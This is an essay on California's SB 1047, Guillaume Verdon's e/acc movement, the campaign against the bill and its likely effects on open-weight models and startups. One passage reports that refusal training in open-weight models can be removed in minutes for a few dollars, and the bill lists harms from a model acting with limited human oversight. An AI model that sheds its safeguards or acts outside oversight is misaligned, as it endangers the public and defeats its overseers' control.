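# Beff Jezos, effective accelerationism and the fight against California's SB 1047

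## SB 1047, Guillaume Verdon and effective accelerationism

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. One of its opponents was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs the chip startup Extropic and posts on X (formerly Twitter) as Beff Jezos. Verdon co-founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began on Twitter in 2022 and advocates developing technology, above all AI, as fast as possible. He and allies such as the Alliance for the Future, a Washington nonprofit that lists him as a board member, argued that the bill would hurt startups and open-source AI. In this debate, "open source" usually meant open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the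 bill on 29 September 2024 (*SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024).

### What the bill required

Legislators amended SB 1047 many times, and people on both sides often argued about outdated versions. The provisions below come from the enrolled text, the final version that both houses approved (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024).

The bill's duties applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a model was covered if training it both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and used computing power that cost more than $100 million. (Engineers call each operation a FLOP and use the total as a rough measure of a model's scale.) The developer estimated the cost using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training.

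A model could also be covered through fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model to change what it does. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and legally become its developer. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the two computing thresholds every year. It could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have been adjusted only for inflation.

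The bill defined a "covered model derivative" as an unmodified copy of a covered model, a copy altered by means other than fine-tuning, a copy fine-tuned below the threshold, or a copy combined with other software. The clause on fine-tuned copies is clumsily drafted, because it mentions only those whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and so, read literally, excludes cheaper fine-tunes. The definition was especially important for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can make a derivative, and some of the original developer's duties extended to derivatives.

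What the developer had to guard against was "critical harm". The bill listed:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- the same scale of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
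- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

SB 1047 did not define "mass casualties," but its exclusions were more precise. A harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, or if the covered model was only part of a larger piece of software and had not materially contributed to the harm.

The bill's requirements applied before training began. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated and well-funded attackers. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training and the operation of the model and every derivative the developer controlled. The definition excluded copies on other people's machines. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol describing its tests for critical harm, its safeguards, and the conditions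 under which it would shut the model down. Senior staff had to be responsible for carrying out the protocol. A redacted copy would be public, and the Attorney General could request the full one.

Before releasing the model, or using it for much beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer then had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill forbade release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

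"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, and it leaves much to judgment. The enrolled text listed four factors for a court to weigh: the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. None of the four was conclusive, so a developer could write and follow a decent protocol and still not be certain that a court would find its care sufficient.

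Further duties applied for as long as the model stayed in use. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of them. Developers could not stop employees from taking concerns to the Attorney General or the state's Labor Commissioner, or punish them for it. This whistleblower protection also covered contractors and unpaid safety advisers, and it applied to warnings about any AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including models too small for the bill's other duties.

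The bill also required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work. It applied to clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that rate would reach the 10^26-operation threshold in about twelve days.

The bill gave enforcement to the Attorney General, who could sue for damages, court orders and, in some cases, civil penalties. The largest penalties applied only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one, so a developer that spent $100 million on that computing power faced at most $10 million and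 then $30 million. Employees whom a company silenced or punished could ask a court for an injunction, but the bill created no new right for members of the public to sue. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the open-source community, would have approved the state's regulations. Successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that earlier drafts also set up an enforcement-minded agency, the Frontier Model Division, which legislators removed in August 2024.

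### From introduction to the governor's desk

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Action California and Encode Justice, all advocacy groups, sponsored it. In his office's press release *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, Wiener called the bill a "light touch" measure that would write into law commitments the largest AI companies had already made voluntarily.

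The action history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) gives these votes:

| Date in 2024 | Vote | Ayes | Noes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
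| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Full Senate, on the Assembly's amendments | 30 | 9 |

Some same-day counts of the Assembly vote differ. The Los Angeles Times, in *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), reported 41 to 9, and Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, reported 49 to 15. The bill passed by either count. It went through ten sets of amendments before reaching the governor on 9 September.

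Opposition to SB 1047 grew over the summer, while the bill was in the Assembly. Only one senator voted against it in May. By the end of August, nine senators opposed it, as did 16 members of the Assembly, where another 15 did not vote.

### Guillaume Verdon and Beff Jezos

Verdon is a Canadian who studied mathematics and physics at McGill University, then worked on quantum information at the University of Waterloo. He specialized in quantum machine learning, in which researchers try to run learning algorithms on quantum computers or use such algorithms to study quantum systems. At Google he was a key contributor to TensorFlow Quantum, a software library for quantum machine learning. In 2022 he left the quantum field and founded Extropic with Trevor McCourt, who had worked with him on TensorFlow Quantum. Ordinary chips store bits that are either 0 or 1, but Extropic set out to build chips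 whose bits fluctuate between the two with controllable probabilities. The theory was that AI programs, which do a lot of statistical sampling, would cost less to run on such chips.

Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), an interview with him, puts the company's seed funding at about $14 million. It describes the company's aim as making artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work that people can) arrive soon and keeping it beyond the control of any single corporation or government. Verdon thus had a financial interest in the fast growth of AI as well as a belief in it. SB 1047 itself, though, put no duties on chipmakers.

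Few people knew until December 2023 that Verdon was Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder. In *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?*, Forbes matched details that Jezos had let slip about himself with public facts about Verdon. Catalin Grigoras, who directs the National Center for Media Forensics, then compared recordings of Jezos with talks by Verdon. He found it 2,954,870 times more likely that the voice in one recording was Verdon's than that it was anybody else's. Voice comparison can't really be that precise, but Verdon confirmed in an interview with Forbes that the account was his.

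Forbes said the article was in the public interest because the account's influence was growing. The technology outlet Pirate Wires called it doxing, the exposure of a private identity against the person's wishes, and objected that Verdon had given the interview under "extreme emotional duress". Verdon then began to speak openly as himself, as Fortune (2023) reported at the end of that month, and appeared on Lex Fridman's popular podcast. When Wiener introduced SB 1047 two months later, Verdon was publicly known to be Beff Jezos.

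### Why e/acc wants acceleration

Jezos announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in a tweet in May 2022. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports that he called it a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere" and that several readers replied asking what e/acc was. The name combines "effective altruism" and "accelerationism". Effective altruism is a movement that seeks the most useful ways of doing good, and many of its members regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Accelerationism, which goes back to the philosopher Nick Land, holds that capitalism and technology should move faster.

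Opposition to AI safety was part of effective accelerationism from the start. In a March 2023 conversation, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Beff recalled meeting the pseudonymous bayeslord and a few others in Twitter's live audio rooms, where they talked about the meaning of life. He said they then bonded over mocking effective altruists, AI safety and, more broadly, people who want to control how others live. Members of the movement later settled on "decels" for those who want to slow technology down.

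The fullest early statement of the doctrine is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published that July. It is a list of quick notes containing an argument that starts from physics. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and dissipate more of that energy. Jezos and bayeslord call this "dissipative adaptation" and read it very broadly, claiming that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy, the disordered form in which it can do no more work. Living things are good at this, and living things that copy themselves are better, so evolution becomes a special case of the principle.

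The next step in the argument is intelligence, which does within one lifetime what evolution does over many generations, finding patterns in the world that help an organism get resources. Companies and states are larger organisms made of many people. In a market they compete for resources, which tend to flow to whichever of them is most useful to civilisation as a whole. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence. On this account, a civilisation that grows smarter and uses more energy is moving in the direction the universe already tends, and e/acc proposes to help it along, which they call following the "will of the universe". e/acc gives the human body no special status. Jezos counts himself a post-humanist, and the *Notes* argue that intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms if it is to spread to the stars.

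Jezos and bayeslord base their distrust of central control on a theorem from genetics. Ronald Fisher showed that natural selection raises the average fitness of a population at a rate that depends on how much fitness varies within it. If every member is equally fit, improvement stops. Jezos and bayeslord argue that a civilisation likewise needs many different experiments running at once, and that central planners reduce this variety because a uniform system is easier to control. They also argue that regulators work from crude models of a chaotic system they never fully see, and that even total surveillance would not help, because the system is too complex for any model a human can read. They add that information decays on its way up a hierarchy and that corruption at the top spoils everything below it.

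When a new technology appears, the authors want the market to discover its uses, and they argue that "over-regulating technologies" suppresses variety and so slows progress. They contrast this view with that of what they call the "anti-AGI factions" of effective altruism. Their argument opposes only excessive regulation and doesn't explain how to tell when regulation is excessive. But because it treats almost any top-down rule as a loss of variety, it creates a strong presumption against laws like SB 1047. The argument also borrows loosely from Fisher, whose theorem concerns heritable differences in a breeding population and applies to companies and laws only by analogy.

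A reader commenting beneath the *Notes* criticizes their weakest step by imagining a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should return its nutrients to the soil. The biology may be sound, but nobody would accept it as a reason to let her die. Physics can describe which futures are likely, but it cannot by itself make them good, and the *Notes* move from "likely" to "good" without an argument.

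Jezos and bayeslord already give one reply in the *Notes*, where they warn that a civilisation which tries to hold still will fail catastrophically and be overtaken by one that keeps adapting. This makes growth a condition of survival, and a person could want it for that reason without caring about entropy at all. A defender of the movement gives another reply in the LessWrong discussion *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*. In response to the charge that e/acc would accept an AI that killed everyone, the defender points out that Jezos values a world with more consciousness above one with less.

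That helps, but it concedes the objection. If growth is good because consciousness is valuable, thermodynamics is no longer what makes it good. The defender then says the real disagreement is about whether markets by themselves push AI towards behaviour that people want. The *Notes* offer little on that question. They assert that "zombie" intelligences without consciousness would lose out to conscious ones, but give no evidence. The analogy with evolution does not settle the matter either, because selection works by letting failures happen and keeping what survives, and SB 1047's supporters did not want the harms it listed to happen even once.

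## What Verdon and his allies said and did against the bill

Verdon's strongest recorded statement against SB 1047 is two sentences from September 2024, when the bill was already awaiting Newsom's decision. His allies started months earlier and wrote far more. The most prolific was Brian Chau, a former machine learning engineer who ran the Alliance for the Future. Chau's words are easy to mistake for Verdon's because the two men belonged to the same organisation and used the same vocabulary.

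### The Alliance for the Future

Alliance for the Future's *About Us* describes the group as a coalition of entrepreneurs, technologists and policy experts who came together to oppose an "escalating panic around AI". Its founders thought the public and legislators were only starting to make up their minds about the technology, and they wanted people who understood it to speak with those who would write the rules.

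The group was small. Perry Metzger, a computer scientist who was running an unannounced AI startup, chaired the board. The other two listed members are Verdon and Jon Askonas, who teaches politics at the Catholic University of America and is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Van Lindberg, an intellectual property lawyer, and Neil Siefring, a former senior congressional staffer, were advisers. Chau was executive director, and the Alliance now lists him among its alumni.

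That list must date from after Chau's departure, so by itself it can't show who sat on the board during the fight over SB 1047. But Transformer, an AI policy publication, named Verdon as a board member in *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks*, an investigation it ran while the Alliance was campaigning against the bill. Directors oversee a nonprofit, so Verdon shared responsibility for what the Alliance did. His seat doesn't show that he drafted or approved any particular message, and Chau published much of his case in his own newsletter.

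### "Fast tracked": the spring of 2024

The bill attracted little notice for about its first eleven weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, recalled in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* that the San Francisco Chronicle and the Washington Post had both covered it without much effect, and that many strong objections then appeared on Twitter and Substack. Mowshowitz is a partisan witness because he supported the bill, but he followed the argument almost daily.

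On 2 May, in *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047* (2024), Mowshowitz traced the outburst to a claim that legislators had "fast tracked" the bill. He called the claim disputed and seemingly incorrect. Chau had made it in a thread on X, and according to Transformer, Senator Wiener rejected it. The bill's timeline supports Wiener, since it had passed two Senate committees by the time of the outburst and the final vote was still nearly four months away.

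The Alliance then issued a call to action, warning that an "unaccountable Frontier Model Division" with police powers could jail developers for the "thoughtcrime of doing AI research". Transformer counted these among several false claims in the appeal. The jail claim did have a source in early drafts of the bill, which offered developers a "limited duty exemption" if they certified that their model could not do certain dangerous things. A developer who lied to the state in the certificate could face prosecution for perjury, though not for doing research.

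After the Senate passed the bill on 21 May, Chau expanded his case, arguing that compliance would overwhelm startups and entrench the largest companies, and that the Frontier Model Division would hand power to unelected "decels". He said developers would have to either claim the exemption and risk a felony charge or spend months or years on paperwork. He also cited a Senate committee's estimate that the perjury provision could cost counties hundreds of thousands of dollars in extra incarceration. Mowshowitz disagreed about the exemption, arguing in *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* (2024) that it had only ever narrowed the bill, and that the opponents who got it removed had misunderstood it.

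On open source, Chau objected to the bill's treatment of derivative models, which in the early drafts included any combination of a model with other software. He argued that if an AI wrote a harmless email of introduction and someone else added a link to malware and sent it out, the AI's developer could be liable. He also expected the computing threshold to cover more companies each year as computing got cheaper. He preferred a bipartisan plan in Congress, led by Senator Chuck Schumer, that prioritized funding AI research over restricting it.

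Chau also attacked the people behind the bill. He called the Center for AI Safety, whose action fund co-sponsored it, an extremist organisation, and tied its cause to Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Both men had given heavily to effective altruist causes. Chau inferred from this that the bill's purpose was to harm AI research itself. The inference is weak. A donor's beliefs may explain why a group sponsors a bill, but a court would have applied the text, and by the summer legislators were rewriting it in response to companies as well as sponsors.

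Transformer collected posts in which Chau had disparaged women and Black people, including a January 2024 piece on AI deepfakes in which he falsely called George Floyd a "domestic abuser". Chau did not respond to the publication's request for comment. The posts are not evidence about Verdon's views or about whether Chau read SB 1047 correctly.

### August: the amendments and the pressure on Anthropic

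In mid-August the Assembly Appropriations Committee amended the bill heavily. Chau responded in *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* (2024), conceding that it had "genuinely improved in some ways", above all on criminal liability. But he wrote that the bill had gone from nuking Silicon Valley three times to nuking it twice, and that it would now only fine researchers, but by enough to bankrupt any individual or small company. He also dismissed the abolition of the Frontier Model Division as a change of name, because a Board of Frontier Models remained. This seems to conflict with the final text, which left enforcement to the Attorney General.

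Chau argued that Wiener could have made these changes in April but held them back until August to win good publicity, much as a startup stages a product launch. At least some of the August changes, however, were a response to requests that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made that summer. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on 21 August that it had proposed a set of amendments several weeks earlier and that legislators had adopted many of them.

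In a lukewarm letter, Anthropic judged that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain. It placed the amended bill about halfway between the original and the version it had asked for. Mowshowitz thought this understated the concessions, and estimated that Anthropic had won at least three quarters of what it wanted, weighted by importance. He also noted that the company had not formally endorsed the bill.

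Even this brought calls to punish Anthropic. A post urging a boycott spread on X and drew more than 600,000 views, according to Mowshowitz, who did not name its author. Garry Tan, the chief executive of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, warned Anthropic that companies building its models into their products were "actively paying attention" to how "decelerationist" its policy staff made the company. Many of these paying customers are startups of the kind Y Combinator funds, so the threat was credible.

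In *E/acc Cancel Culture?* (2024), Chau wrote that his gut reaction to the viral post was dislike. The post reminded him of "purity spirals", in which members of a movement earn status by persecuting people and end up scapegoating some who did nothing wrong. Yet he fully endorsed Tan's position, arguing that people respond to incentives and should have an incentive not to support legislation like SB 1047.

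Chau therefore tried to sort the targets. He thought boycotts or ostracism could be useful against whole companies such as Anthropic, legislators such as Wiener, activists such as Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and funders such as Moskovitz and his foundation, Open Philanthropy. He wanted people to leave alone anyone trying to stay out of politics, anonymous accounts, and people who post online but have no real power. Anthropic's employees fell in between. Chau wrote that staff at such companies disagree among themselves and are often justified in putting their work ahead of a public stand, so he advised judging the company only by its official position.

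Chau labeled the two groups "effective" and "ineffective", which is a test of effectiveness rather than fairness, though his worry about scapegoats shows that he was thinking about fairness too. He still treated a company's cautious letter to a governor as grounds for a boycott. If companies routinely faced boycotts for partial support, others would have had a reason to keep quiet whatever they thought of the bill. Mowshowitz believed this was already happening, and that founders and investors who voiced support risked losing contacts and funding.

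One of his own examples offers evidence on both sides. Aidan McLau of Topology AI, who calls himself an accelerationist and a libertarian, announced his support for SB 1047 as if he were coming out of the closet. He described a general stigma among AI founders against backing regulation, but wrote that many of the opponents he had talked to were smart, patient and fair. McLau's case also shows that a person could want both faster AI and this bill. He compared the bill to seatbelts and driving licences, which spared society from having to ban cars.

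### What Verdon himself said

Few of Verdon's own posts on SB 1047 are documented. When Elon Musk announced in late August that California should probably pass the bill, Mowshowitz reports, Beff Jezos responded in the same vein as Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Mowshowitz doesn't quote the Jezos post or say how widely it was seen. No other post by the account about the bill has surfaced with a date and a text. Verdon may well have written more, since posts on X are easy to delete and hard to search, but it would be unfair to attribute Chau's statements to him.

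Verdon did leave a signature and a comment. In September opponents of the bill gathered signatures for an *Open Letter* (2024) asking Newsom to veto it. The online version gives its last update as 16 September 2023, evidently a slip for 2024, because the bill did not exist in 2023. By then the letter had 228 entries, though at least four people appear twice. Two Berkeley professors, Ion Stoica and Joseph Gonzalez, head the list. Verdon is number 21, Chau is 102 and Trevor McCourt, Verdon's partner at Extropic, is 119.

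Signatories of the letter could add a message to the governor, and Verdon used his to ask for a veto. He predicted that the bill would seriously damage AI development in California and elsewhere, and that small startups would suffer most because they would be "paralyzed by the regulatory ambiguity".

In his own message, Verdon complained about uncertainty and wrote about startups. He did not mention open source, prison, effective altruism or the motives of the bill's sponsors. The claim that SB 1047 would "stifle open-source AI development" comes from the letter, which he signed and so presumably agreed with. Chau, by contrast, asked Newsom to protect the open research, development and distribution of software, and did not mention startups.

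Verdon did not explain which part of the bill he found ambiguous. Other signatories were more specific. Danielle Fong, who runs the energy company Lightcell, wrote that the standard of "reasonable care" was insufficiently clear. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, expected companies to guess what a court would find reasonable and then copy one another, since doing what everyone else does is the safest defence in a lawsuit. He warned that this would produce a monoculture in AI safety. Chilson's argument, which Verdon himself did not make, is close to the one in the *Notes* that top-down rules destroy variety.

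The letter is also milder than e/acc doctrine. Its signatories, including Verdon, said they were "all for thoughtful regulation of AI", provided that it rested on evidence and made AI concretely safer. This doesn't contradict the *Notes*, though few of their readers would have guessed that one of the two authors supported any regulation. The letter is only slight evidence that Verdon had softened, because people often sign open letters they would have worded differently.

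### How far it was one campaign

The Alliance's part was organised, with a director, a board and a public call to action, but the rest of the effort looks more like a loose network. Chau sent his readers to critiques by other people, including one from the Foundation for American Innovation, where Askonas is a fellow, and recommended the policy writer Dean Ball's account of the August amendments. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a technology industry group's catalogue of opposition to the bill, names Metzger and Askonas as individual opponents. Neither appears on the September letter, which would be odd if the Alliance had been running it. When the anger turned on Anthropic, Chau tried to restrain some of it, which suggests he did not control it.

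On this evidence, Verdon's practical role was modest. He sat on the board of a group that fought the bill, signed a letter along with his co-founder, and posted at least once when Musk endorsed the bill. Nothing shows that he drafted the Alliance's appeal, directed Chau or called for the boycott.

Others also adopted his movement's language. By the summer of 2024 Chau was applying "decel" to a state agency and Tan was using the longer form to warn a supplier. Mowshowitz complained that opponents now applied "decel" to anyone who questioned moving fast, and said readers should take it as a slur. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, expressed the same preference for speed more politely, writing that California should lead the way on "accelerating AI (safely)" and not create a template for slowing it down.

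## Would the bill have harmed open-source AI and startups?

In September 2024, Verdon warned, both on his own and in the letter he signed, that SB 1047 would harm startups and open-source AI. The bill's text was final by then, but opponents had developed most of their arguments in the spring and summer, in response to drafts that differed in the clauses they cared about most. Each argument therefore needs to be checked against both the drafts and the final text.

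Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary the think tank published two days before the veto, accuses opponents of wrongly claiming that developers would have to prove their models safe, that an honest mistake could send them to jail, that they would need a kill switch even for models they had released, and that the bill applied to small companies. Brookings is right about most of this, but it misreads one provision of the final version. It also admits that the May text had a real flaw and that the June text was ambiguous.

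### Open-weight models

The open-source argument assumes that a developer is responsible for modified copies of its model and can't control those copies once the weights are public. Opponents concluded that a prudent company would stop publishing weights. In April, Jeremy Howard, who runs the research lab Answer.AI and created fastai, a popular library for training models, made this argument to the bill's authors in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard, 2024).

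Nobody seriously disputed that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Brookings says this took 45 minutes and less than $2.50 with the leading open models of the time.

The version of the bill that the California Legislature printed on 16 April did make developers responsible for modified copies of their models. It defined a derivative model as any copy of a model, modified or not, or any combination of it with other software. The only exclusion was a model trained entirely independently. The original developer had to write a safety protocol giving reasonable assurance either that it would not enable anyone to produce a derivative with a "hazardous capability" or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm. A hazardous capability was one that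 made critical harm significantly easier to cause, even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model.

This definition set no upper limit on retraining. Somebody could download a model and spend more on retraining it than the developer had spent on building it, and the developer would still be responsible for the result. Brookings calls this a real problem with the bill. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* said this would be a weird thing to do, since anyone with that much computing power should just train their own model, but conceded that it was possible in theory. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that found the bill reasonable overall, asked for a clearer definition. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, dated 20 May 2024, Senator Wiener said he was considering one.

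Legislators revised the definition in three steps. On 5 June they excluded any model fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original. Later that month they replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, and in August they added the $10 million minimum. Responsibility for a model fine-tuned beyond both thresholds passed to the fine-tuner.

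At first, the computing threshold would have mattered more than the $10 million figure people usually used to describe this rule. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* put the cost of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million in July 2024. At that price, the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $30 million to reach, so the original developer would have remained responsible for a model that another company spent $15 million fine-tuning. The $10 million figure would have become the deciding threshold only after the price of computing had fallen by two-thirds.

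The kill-switch dispute was about the definition of "full shutdown". In April the term meant stopping a model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer controlled by "a person", but the bill did not specify which person. In his May letter, Wiener explained that the duty fell on the original developer and ended when the weights were released. The California Legislature wrote most of this into the 5 June text, which also exempted models people had obtained under a standard licence.

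A rewrite two weeks later made the clause less clear. It listed "a covered model" and, separately, "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer", so the words about control seemed to apply only to derivatives. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued from this wording that the duty applied to every covered model, whoever held it. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, also warned that the kill switch would end open source. Wiener had the better reading, because an unmodified copy was itself a derivative, but the clause was easy to misread. In August legislators attached "controlled by a developer" to both items, and after that the objection had no basis in the text.

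### What remained for a company like Meta

Meta published the largest open-weight models in the United States, but the bill would not have covered any of them. The biggest, Llama 3.1, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold. The next generation could easily have crossed it, and Meta would then have owed a duty of reasonable care for the model's derivatives as well as the model itself.

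People outside Meta would have made most of those derivatives, at little cost. The bill's final definition of a derivative was clumsily drafted and left a gap for fine-tunes costing under $10 million, and Meta's lawyers might have tried to use it. In his clause-by-clause *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz assumed that the original developer remained responsible for these fine-tunes. The gap would have been a poor defence anyway, because Meta's tests would have had to assess the risks of "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

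Meta could not have passed its liability on to users either. The final text from the California Legislature voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability to someone else in exchange for access to its products, so a licence making downloaders responsible would not have protected Meta. The exclusion for information available elsewhere would have helped unless the only other source of the dangerous instructions was another covered model, such as one behind a rival's chatbot.

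Supporters replied that developers could already be sued. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March text, points out that California law makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. Anyone could therefore sue Meta with or without SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz answered that contracts between developers and users usually rule out negligence claims for purely economic loss. That answer is weak for the harms the bill covered, because the victims of a biological weapon or an attack on the power grid would mostly have no contract with the developer.

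Critics had a better reply available. A negligence suit follows an injury, whereas SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask a court to stop an unreasonably risky release beforehand. The final text required actual or imminent harm only for the largest penalties, not for injunctions, so Brookings is wrong that after August the state could sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent. The June text had required such harm for injunctions but not for the largest penalties.

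Understanding AI made the strongest version of the critics' case by comparing Meta to a truck manufacturer. No manufacturer could certify that its trucks would never carry a bomb, yet nobody would ban trucks for that reason. Similarly, a future model might help with a cyberattack costing $500 million but do even more to help defenders find weaknesses. It was unclear whether Meta could cite those benefits in its defence, and corporate lawyers tend to advise against risking millions of dollars on an unclear law.

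That article appeared before the August amendments, which replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Mowshowitz argued that the new standard does involve weighing costs against benefits. He accepted that it might still make some releases impossible, but thought that a company shouldn't publish a model if it can't do so without negligently risking a catastrophe.

The objection still applied after the amendments, but in a narrower form than "SB 1047 bans open source". The bill would have discouraged the release of some very large models. How many depends on how dangerous such models turn out to be, which Verdon and Mowshowitz would have disagreed about regardless of the bill's contents.

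### Whether startups would be covered

Opponents thought the bill would hurt startups by regulating them directly, depriving them of open models, or frightening them with vague duties. The first claim had some merit in the spring. At that time, the bill covered a model if it took more than 10^26 operations to train, or if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with that much computing power "in 2024". Neither test had a minimum cost.

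The words "in 2024" fixed the performance test at that year's level, but the same performance gets cheaper to reach every year, so more and smaller companies would have met the test over time. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the phrase was accidentally left in from an earlier draft and Wiener had already agreed to delete it, but it was still there in May. The test also required developers to predict a model's benchmark scores before training it. Wiener assured people in May that the bill affected only models costing over $100 million, but that figure reflected prices at the time and was not in the bill.

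On 5 June legislators deleted the performance test and added the $100 million minimum. The Assembly's privacy committee stressed in its analysis for the 18 June hearing that only a new law could change that figure. The amendment reversed the trend that opponents had feared, because cheaper computing would now let companies train increasingly powerful models without being covered by the bill. Understanding AI said this might make the bill ineffective.

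Officials couldn't lower the bill's $100 million threshold, but only about a quarter of respondents in an informal survey cited by Mowshowitz were confident of this. In its August letter, Andreessen Horowitz called the figure "largely meaningless" because many AI startups had raised more than that. But the threshold applied to the computing cost of training one model, and a startup's funding also pays for salaries, failed experiments and serving customers. The bill would have covered a young company that spent $100 million on one training run, though few people would call such a company small.

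The firm also claimed that anybody who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. But making a derivative did not in itself make someone a developer, and only developers had duties under the bill. The firm also warned that at least three existing models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and according to Wiener's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26 operations.

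The firm was right on one point, though. Between June and August, the bill set no dollar minimum for the fine-tuning threshold and would have let the Frontier Model Division change the threshold from 2027. A zealous agency could in principle have set it low enough to cover startups. A $10 million minimum added in August prevented this.

The claim that startups would lose open models depends on whether Meta and companies like it would have stopped releasing them. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, told an audience at Y Combinator that open-weight models let more small players bring their ideas to market. If the bill had led developers to keep the largest models private, startups would have been worse off even if they had no duties under it themselves. Mowshowitz points out that moving to Texas would not have helped them, because a model that its developer withholds is unavailable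 everywhere.

Andreessen Horowitz added that a startup could lose its product overnight if a court ordered a developer to shut a model down. This was a real risk for companies that rent access to a model over the internet. A startup running its own downloaded copy would have been safer, because the bill's definition of a shutdown did not cover such copies.

### Guarantees, perjury and vague duties

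The safety standard changed twice. In April, a developer who wanted the limited duty exemption had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. In June this became "reasonable assurance", which under the bill did not mean full or practical certainty, and in August it became reasonable care. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, which attacked the exemption, said developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. This exaggerated even the April wording, though that wording did ask a lot of people who are still learning how to test these systems. Brookings thinks the final standard was probably less rigorous than the one before it but gave companies more legal certainty, because courts have applied reasonable care for centuries.

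Perjury was a smaller risk than the campaign suggested. Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how people would misuse their software. Wiener replied that perjury requires a knowing lie, so honest mistakes and wrong predictions do not qualify. Under the April text, a developer could also correct a good-faith error about the exemption if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and took the model out of use until it complied.

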